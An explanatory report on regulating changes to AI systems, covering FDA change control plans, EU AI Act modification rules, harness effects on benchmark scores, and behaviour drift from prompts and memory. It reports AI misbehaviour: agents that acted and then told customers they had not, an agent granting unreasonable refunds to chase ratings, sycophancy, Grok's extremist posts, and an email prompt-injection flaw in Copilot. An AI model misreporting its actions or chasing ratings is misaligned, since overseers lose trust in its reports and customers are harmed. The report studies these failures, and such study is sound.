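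The fallback is a sensible part of the design. Twenty-nine of the 300 patients had no forced vital capacity reading, so they got version 1's answer, and the update could not make the device worse for them. Only eight of the 29 had the disease, too few to show how well version 1 works for such patients. Including the 29 shrinks any measured gain or loss, because both versions gave them the same answers. Without them, the gain in sensitivity is 4.0 points. If there were a loss, shrinking it would make the non-inferiority test slightly easier to pass.

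### Small losses that add up

A margin that is acceptable for one update can be dangerous over several. Suppose a device starts with 90% sensitivity and loses 3 points in each of five updates. The margin is −10 points and, for simplicity, every confidence interval extends 3 points on either side of the difference.

| Update | Sensitivity | Lower limit against the previous version | Lower limit against the original |
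|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | −6, passes | −6, passes |
| 2 | 84% | −6, passes | −9, passes |
| 3 | 81% | −6, passes | −12, fails |
| 4 | 78% | −6, passes | −15, fails |
| 5 | 75% | −6, passes | −18, fails |

If the maker compares each version only with its predecessor, all five updates pass and the device's sensitivity falls by 15 percentage points, so it misses 250 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 100. Comparing each version with the original stops the decline at the third update.

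The FDA asks makers to compare each changed version of a device with the unmodified device. US law applies the same principle to other companies' products. Makers can get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate has a plan for future changes, the maker of the new device has to compare it with the predicate as it was before any planned changes. A changed version can serve as a predicate only once the FDA has cleared it in a later application, so the standard for comparison can't drop without a review.

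Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention both the original version of Fibresolve and the previous version as the standard for comparison. These were the same for the first update, but the difference will matter if the maker produces a version 3.

Comparing an update only with the original version can also miss a drop from one update to the next. Suppose one update raises sensitivity from 90% to 96% and the next lowers it to 88%. The latest version is 2 points below the original but 8 points below the version hospitals were using. A maker can prevent this by testing each update against both earlier versions.

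### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used this option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter by Dabek and colleagues, who identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

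Almarie and colleagues found a much higher rate for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, only 15 of the other 626 devices (2.4%), from 2023 and 2025, would have had plans. Use would then have fallen sharply just after the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024, which is hard to believe.

Another count supports the lower figure. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found 15 AI-enabled devices with plans up to the end of 2024. If both counts are right, 28 of Dabek and colleagues' 43 date from 2025, a plausible rise after the guidance came out.

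The teams may have counted different things. Almarie and colleagues' table records whether a device's public summary mentions a plan, and a summary might mention one that belongs to the predicate device. This is only a guess, and they warn that they may have missed some plans because summaries were incomplete. Counting those plans would widen the gap between the two papers. Both papers also contain slips. Almarie and colleagues list Fibresolve as a device for liver disease. Carvalho and colleagues report an average of 3,177 supplementary applications per high-risk device, although their own totals give about 32. The 5.4% figure is probably closer to the truth, but even on the higher count, five out of six devices had no plan.

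### Why so few makers use them

Nobody has established the reason. Dabek and colleagues refer to "unidentified barriers" and found that makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, which counts against inexperience as the main explanation. Almarie and colleagues suspect that makers are unsure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice. The guidance was also new for most of the period, and makers of existing devices needed a new application to add a plan.

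The work a plan takes and the time it saves may explain more. Makers don't have to submit a plan, and preparing one adds work to the original application. If the maker and the FDA can't resolve problems with the plan, the FDA may authorise the device only after the maker withdraws it from the application. An authorised plan saves the maker one review for each significant change it covers. Reviews by the most common route took a median of 151 days in 2024, so a maker that expects to change its model once in three years would save about five months in that time. A maker that doesn't yet know what it will want to change can't list specific changes.

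Some makers may also not intend to retrain their models. The devices that Almarie and colleagues counted include many CT scanners and ultrasound machines with some AI in them. The share of devices with plans is therefore likely to be higher among those whose makers do intend to update the model, but none of these counts covers those devices separately.

### Plans for general-purpose models

The FDA says its guidance covers devices that use generative AI, such as language models, but the guidance makes no specific recommendations for them. The main difficulty is that a plan has to keep the device within its intended use, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject has no defined use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) points out that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses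 or unrestricted replacement of the model, but developers of general-purpose models often replace the whole model and expect users to find new uses for it.

If OpenAI had been working under such a plan when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, "improve the model's personality" would have been too vague to list as a change. Even if a regulator had accepted it, the protocol would probably have contained the tests OpenAI was already using, which did not measure sycophancy. Committing to tests in advance makes it harder for the maker to explain away a bad result, but the plan may still omit a test that is needed.

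A plan is more realistic for a language model with one narrow task, like the airline's fault-report sorter. If a hospital product sorted radiology reports by urgency, its plan could allow retraining on new reports if the retrained model met a pass mark for each dangerous kind of error. If the maker uses another company's model, it also needs to control which version it gets. Otherwise the supplier could update the model and put the product outside its plan without the maker knowing.

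Developers of general-purpose models could adopt one part of the method without a regulator, by comparing every release with the same earlier version on the behaviours that matter most. They would need much tighter margins than Fibresolve's 10 points. A loss that large may be tolerable in a tool that finds fewer than half of all cases and that doctors use alongside other evidence, but it would make no sense for a harmful answer that should appear less than once in 100,000 prompts. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need to test each release on 300,000 representative prompts without a failure to show that it stays below that rate.

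## When a modified model needs a new assessment under EU law

The FDA authorises plans for one device at a time, whereas the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI across most of the economy, uses general tests for when a change brings new duties. A change to a system the Act classes as high-risk brings new duties if it affects the system's compliance or purpose. The Act has no test for general-purpose models, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplied one in 2025 based on how much computing the change used.

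### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

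*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains how the Act treats changes made after release. Under Article 3(23), such a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

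Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current customer will keep using the system (European Commission, *Article 43*). The article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use: changes to them are not substantial modifications if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The exception doesn't cover a model that the provider freezes and retrains every quarter, because that model doesn't learn in use. The provider doesn't need the exception, though, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

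This resembles the American plan for medical devices, except that often nobody outside the company approves the list. For every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A maker of recruitment software therefore writes its own list of planned changes, judges them acceptable and later decides whether an update was on the list. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. National authorities can challenge that choice, but only after the product is on the market.

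The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives the recital explaining the rule, sets a lower threshold than the definition. The recital refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, while the definition refers to a change that does affect it. For handwritten software, an impact analysis would usually show whether a change affects compliance. For a fine-tuned model, the difference in wording could determine whether a new assessment is needed, because almost any fine-tuning may affect accuracy or robustness somewhere, even though the provider's tests may find no effect.

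The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, says that makers who need a new assessment don't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. Impact analysis allowed the maker of the altitude alert to avoid repeating work in the same way, but this is much harder to justify after fine-tuning.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates will not move if the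 standards are late again. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and according to the Commission's page, the text there does not yet reflect the amendments.

According to Legal 500, a high-risk system released before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For a recruitment tool released in 2026, the size of a later update could therefore determine whether the Act's high-risk rules apply. This gives its maker a reason to keep updates small or to describe them as small.

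### Borderline changes

To illustrate the difficulty, CERRE uses the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The vendor has assessed the tool for that purpose. The paper then considers several changes, of which only the first is a fairly clear case.

| Change to the recruitment tool | How the definition applies |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos | Probably substantial, because the purpose, data and functions are all new |
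| The retailer uses it for all its job adverts | Unclear, because the listed purpose is the same but the tool affects more people |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Depends on what the first assessment planned for, since accuracy may shift between groups |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page | Unclear, because the risk may change although the code and model do not |
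| The vendor replaces the underlying language model, which significantly changes accuracy | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

The retraining case shows how much depends on the first assessment. The same retraining run, with the same shift in accuracy, is a routine update if the vendor planned for it and may be a substantial modification if not. This distinction makes sense if planning means working out acceptable limits beforehand, and CERRE says that changes still have to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. It makes much less sense if the vendor merely wrote that it would retrain the model from time to time.

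Changes are harder still to judge when one system depends on another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses system A to estimate patients' risk before surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration and sets its alarm thresholds partly from A's estimate, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients to avoid needless alarms. The maker of A recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan it declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Judged by itself, this change is unlikely to be a substantial modification. But if A now rates some patients as lower risk, C will wait longer before raising the alarm for them, although nobody has changed C or tested it with the new scores. The cockpit radio routine had the same problem when the altitude tone moved from 500 to 600 feet, but one maker was responsible for the whole program and could trace the dependency.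 The hospital's systems come from different vendors, and the definition of substantial modification applies to each system separately.

In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act's rules on AI models, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that these should include criteria based on changes in a system's functions and behaviour, and lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial. EU guidance on medical device software already has such examples. Besides changes to the model, the factors to consider would include new tools, revised system prompts, altered filters and changes in human oversight.

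CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or input, and they have an obvious interest in that outcome, though the paper states that the views are its author's own. The paper also suggests periodic checks of whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, a safeguard that would burden companies. Without such checks, small losses could accumulate, as in the example of the five medical device updates.

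### Who becomes the provider

The company that changes a system often did not build it. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version. The retailer that adapts its recruitment tool to judge promotions would take on the vendor's previous duties, including the conformity assessment.

A company can also become a provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In CERRE's example, a company licenses a general chatbot and writes prompts that make it rank job applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed the model's weights. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and people in human resources use it to summarise CVs, then rank the applicants themselves.

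The original provider must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate duty on component suppliers has no such exception, so CERRE considers it unclear how far the statement protects them. The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, which may have thousands of customers and know little about what they have built.

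### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no assessed purpose to compare a new version with, so the test for high-risk systems doesn't fit it. The Act instead requires its provider to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

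The Act recognises that modifying a model can produce a new one, but does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

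Developers often keep their models' training compute secret. A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute instead uses a third of the compute threshold for that model's category. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the substitute threshold for models in that category is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For other models, the Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so the substitute is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

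The 2025 consultation draft set a lower figure of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The Commission raised the underlying threshold tenfold after deciding that some of its reference models, which came from academic and non-profit groups, were unrepresentative. CERRE still cited the July 2025 guidelines as current in June 2026, though the Commission has said it may revise them as technology and the market change.

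A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models and must notify the Commission. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently reach the threshold, which is mainly forward-looking.

### A small fine-tuning run against the threshold

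The European Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. For language models, engineers often use the approximation

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words that the model reads. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights leaves the number of parameters the same, so it cancels out of the comparison:

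fine-tuning compute / original compute ≈ fine-tuning tokens / original tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another company then fine-tunes it for one pass over 6,000 examples of 250 tokens each, or 1.5 million tokens. This takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the original compute. To reach a third of the original compute, the company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, which is 20 billion examples of that length or more than three million passes over its 6,000 examples.

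The result hardly changes if the company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. Because that model falls just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, the substitute threshold would normally be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. This is one-ninetieth of the true threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but still 37,000 times the compute the company used.

Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on about six thousand examples, and it became misaligned. If the company's run has a similar effect, its model will behave very differently from the one described in the original developer's documentation, but the compute criterion still won't make the company a provider.

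The company might have other duties. If it sells the model as a recruitment tool, the high-risk rules will apply to the whole system, however little computing the fine-tuning took. But if it offers the model as a chatbot for general conversation, the Act may require little more than telling users they are dealing with an AI. The company then has no duty under the model rules to test whether its changes made the chatbot dangerous.

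The original developer isn't well placed to do that testing. The European Commission justifies shifting duties above the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the effects of smaller modifications are easier to foresee. The fine-tuning experiments give little support for that, since even a different random seed could change the outcome.

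A significant change in systemic risk might make someone a provider even after a training run well below the one-third figure. That figure is only indicative, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment. But the guidelines expressly allow exceptions in both directions to the compute figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and they contain no similar sentence for modifiers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also treats the one-third figure as the condition itself. A company that fine-tunes on a small scale can therefore reasonably expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider.

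When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them made the modification. If the developer made it, the fine-tuned version would count as part of the developer's own model, and the developer's duties for that model would continue to cover it.

### Measuring computing or measuring behaviour

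The strongest reason for using compute is that a company can calculate it in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. The company can then find out whether it will become a provider while it can still change its plans, and regulators can check the same figure. A ratio also treats models of different sizes alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It excludes almost all small firms, which matters if thousands of them make minor adaptations each year.

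The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a response to the 2025 consultation filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, prefers direct evaluations of capability but accepts that compute could provide legal certainty in the near term.

Compute is a weak test because it measures only the size of a training run, not its content. In the GPT-4o experiments, for example, training on secure code and training on insecure code could take the same amount of compute. Some changes, such as a new system prompt, a connection to outside tools or the removal of a filter, use no training compute and leave the weights unchanged, but can still make a model much more dangerous.

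A behavioural test would compare the modified model with the original, and duties would apply if the two differed enough in ways that matter. This would be closer to the Commission's principle, which concerns changes in the model's capabilities and risk. It would also avoid placing duties on a company that used a lot of computing to teach a model a new language without making it more dangerous.

Such a test would take a lot of computing, though. Suppose the company in the example ran the 300,000 prompts that the 3/n rule requires for a limit of one harmful answer in 100,000. If the model processed 500 tokens for each prompt, the test would involve 150 million tokens, a hundred times as many as the fine-tuning. Running a model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it, so the test would use roughly 33 times as much computing as the fine-tuning, not counting the work of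 judging the answers. The company would also learn its legal position only after training the model, and it could get a different result by repeating the run.

Somebody would also have to choose which behaviours to test. A fixed list written before April 2025 would have missed sycophancy, and companies could tune their models to pass the listed tests. If each company chose its own tests, the companies that looked least carefully would find the fewest changes.

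The Commission gives three reasons for its compute threshold, which don't support it equally well. The first is that so much computing implies a lot of new data, which may be relevant to copyright and to the public summary of training content. Compute is a sensible guide to this, because the amount of data largely determines it. The second is that the change in the model justifies new documentation, which is plausible for very large runs. The third is that systemic risk will have changed, but compute is a poor guide to that, since a short run on the wrong data can do more harm than a long one on good data. The rules would fit these reasons better if they kept the one-third threshold for documentation and copyright, and asked anyone who fine-tunes a model with systemic risk to run a small set of standard safety tests. The tests would miss rare failures, but a few hundred prompts would be enough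 to detect a rate of malicious answers like the one in the insecure-code experiments, provided the prompts covered subjects outside the new training.

### When the original provider updates its model

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the company that made the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, stresses that later development by the original provider never creates a new model. The European Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run, including fine-tuning after release, as part of one model's lifecycle. It chose this broad reading because developers continually merge, compress and retrain their models, so it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins.

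Throughout that lifecycle, the provider must keep its documentation up to date and continue to apply its copyright policy. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. These duties do not require a regulator's approval before an update. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

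OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o before any of these duties applied. The Commission would regard a similarly updated model today as the same model. If it were a model with systemic risk, releasing the new version to hundreds of millions of people would be a natural point for a thorough assessment. But that assessment need not include a test for flattery, and the provider could still release the update if its own assessment found nothing wrong.

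Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's commitment on who manages systemic risk. Under this commitment, providers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and describe the allocation in their safety framework. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A clear allocation would at least establish who has to respond to a warning like the one OpenAI's testers gave in April 2025, and who checks the response.

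CERRE notes that an A/B test of an updated model could count either as research before release or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, the provider of a high-risk system could need a new conformity assessment before it has finished testing whether the change is an improvement. The Act provides for supervised testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, with a plan, registration and users' consent, but has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

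An update that doesn't count as a new model for its developer may still count as a substantial modification of a customer's product. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that when a developer retrains a model, a medical product built on it can behave differently even though the hospital has done nothing. The product's maker then has to decide whether its first assessment anticipated the change, which requires information from the developer. The maker may have no contractual means of getting that information, so the paper recommends making documentation a condition of purchase.

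## Changes in behaviour without retraining

A product's behaviour can change even when nobody retrains the model. A language model computes its answer from its weights and from the text it receives, and the user writes only part of that text:

answer = model(weights, instructions + retrieved documents + memory + tool results + request)

Most of the text in a language model's input comes from the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and retries. The harness matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task, reading the results of each step before choosing the next. A sentence in the input can make a language model follow a different rule, whereas the altitude alert applies the same rule to every reading. An approval that covers only the model's weights therefore leaves out much of what determines its behaviour.

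### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for OpenAI's flagship model on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation the model uses to think before it acts.

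| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness in July discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI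 benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra show the same effect.

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one point with the Provider Adapter, so how much extra computation helps also depends on the harness.

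ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to test how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Both are reasonable, but readers can easily confuse their scores. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives the model's Provider Adapter score of 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage, including TNW's own, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%.

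### What a low score can show before release

Developers test a model's capabilities before release partly to find out whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how a low score can mislead them. A developer who tested Astra only with the Standard harness at low effort would have seen a score of 17.5%. The Provider Adapter's two features contain no knowledge of the games and stop the harness from discarding the model's own work, so Astra already had the ability to score higher.

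Other people can also improve the harness after release. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but anyone with access to a model can try to improve its harness.

Users can also simply try more often. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

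1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A test that allows one attempt per task would give a result of 1%. To support a claim that a model can't do something, a developer therefore needs to test it with the strongest harness it can build, allow many attempts, leave a margin for improvement and repeat the test when better harnesses appear. A claim about how a product behaves needs a test with the harness the product uses.

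### The usual size of the effect

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is unusually large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a more typical case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. This 9.5-point difference is still well above the two to four points that papers often report as a meaningful advance from one model to another.

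Across many benchmarks, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated both effects together and found that the gap between the best and worst model was about five times the gap between the best and worst harness. A better harness may also help strong models less. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), replacing a minimal harness with OpenHands, a fuller one, added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for its successor. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no harness led consistently on its hard coding tasks, and advises testers to first check how much a score changes when they rerun the same harness.

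These studies measure how well models do a task, while *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measures whether they follow rules. Four models served customers in a simulated bank with rules adapted from EU law, and each model ran in five harnesses on the same 156 cases. A program scored the results from the log of executed actions. On average the harness made little difference, with between 87.3% and 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But one model, Qwen3.8-flash-next, ranged from 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules to 93.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions. It ranked first of the four with the reviewer and last with the search.

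For another model the harness made no detectable difference, and the test of whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites contrary results, including Gringras's study of six models, in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. But a bank can't rely on that average, because it deploys one model in one harness, and the effect for that pair can be large even when the average is small.

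Testers also need to check the agent's actions as well as the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of violations the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. Someone who read only the conversation would have counted these violations as correct refusals.

### Instructions and settings

The system prompt is the easiest part to change, and a change can affect every user within minutes. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, said the cause was an update to code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which restored old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts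 antisemitic, extremist content*, one instruction was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The update, which was live for 16 hours, also led Grok to draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. Wccftech quotes xAI as saying that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

xAI had already had trouble controlling Grok's instructions. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that in February an employee changed them without approval, and Grok briefly suppressed results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After another unauthorised change in May, xAI tightened control over who could edit the prompt. But in July the old instructions came in through a code update, which a restriction on editing the prompt would not necessarily catch. Reviewers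 would have needed to check the complete text that the model received.

This is a company's explanation of its own failure, and it may be incomplete. PolitiFact reports that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, and outsiders can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Even authorised and tested changes can go wrong. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product caused the problem and that the model's weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes each change.

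On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence, but users noticed the loss, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program then cleared reasoning on every turn, so Claude lost its reasoning much as GPT-5.6 Sol had between moves. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or its own staff's use of the program. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

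Anthropic's own engineers made all three changes, so its change control had a record of each one, but it failed to predict their effects. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, measure the effect of individual lines, and release riskier changes gradually.

### Retrieved documents and stored memory

Other text reaches the model without any engineer making a change. Many products search a collection of documents or emails and add what they find to the prompt, so anyone who can edit a document or send an email can influence the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a since-repaired flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a specially written email to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Poor retrieval can also cause problems without an attacker. When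 Huyut's agents had to search for the bank's rules, they broke them in 17.1% of cases where the search found no relevant section, compared with 10.3% of other cases.

Memory is harder to control because the agent writes it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's efforts to improve itself have harmful results. In one experiment, an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it harmful programming requests. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its prompt, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to just 66.9%.

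In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. Ten queries are a small sample, but the case shows why a test at round 50 may provide little evidence about behaviour at round 60.

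In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of the memories makes agents less safe or whether the longer prompt alone does. They let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones in a web browser. With GPT-4o, the success rate on the harmful tasks rose from 37% to 51%. When they replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%. Most of the remembered experience described how to complete tasks, which seems to have made the agents readier to act. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

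An operator who counts violations over time can't tell whether memory is responsible, because the incoming work also changes. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Remembering More, Risking More* with an email agent that processed a mailbox from Enron as the company headed towards collapse. Violations accumulated with and without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of it at different stages and ran the same test prompts with each copy and with an empty memory. They counted a violation only if the agent with the empty memory had answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. The violation rate rose as the memory grew, across several memory designs. Many of the prompts came from a set that had already caused violations in a pilot, so the trend is more informative than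 the rates.

The effect can also be small. In Huyut's bank, 80 harmless entries of customer history raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%. A list of facts about a customer probably changes an agent's behaviour less than a list of strategies for completing tasks, though no experiment here compares them directly. However, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* that memories of traits such as thrift or impatience changed the settings agents chose for their tools, even in tasks where those traits were irrelevant. Choices got worse in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

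An agent with memory does not fit neatly into the distinction between learned and learning systems. Its weights are fixed, so it counts as a learned system, but its behaviour changes as it works. Aviation's requirement to freeze the weights would not prevent these changes.

### Tools, retries and other agents

Some agents write their own tools and keep them. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to extract files from an ordinary archive, and might write a small program to do it. It then had to extract an archive that could contain a file path leading outside the chosen folder. A tool that doesn't check for such paths works on the first task but is dangerous on the second. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was flawed or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The agents were also poor at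 vetting outside tools. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best model refused only 7% of the projects. It refused 69% when told to check for safety.

Retries can also change behaviour if the harness generates several answers and picks one. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the best way to organise a coding agent's work. The resulting design produced three answers and combined them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the design had looked harmless. This was apparently because the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful.

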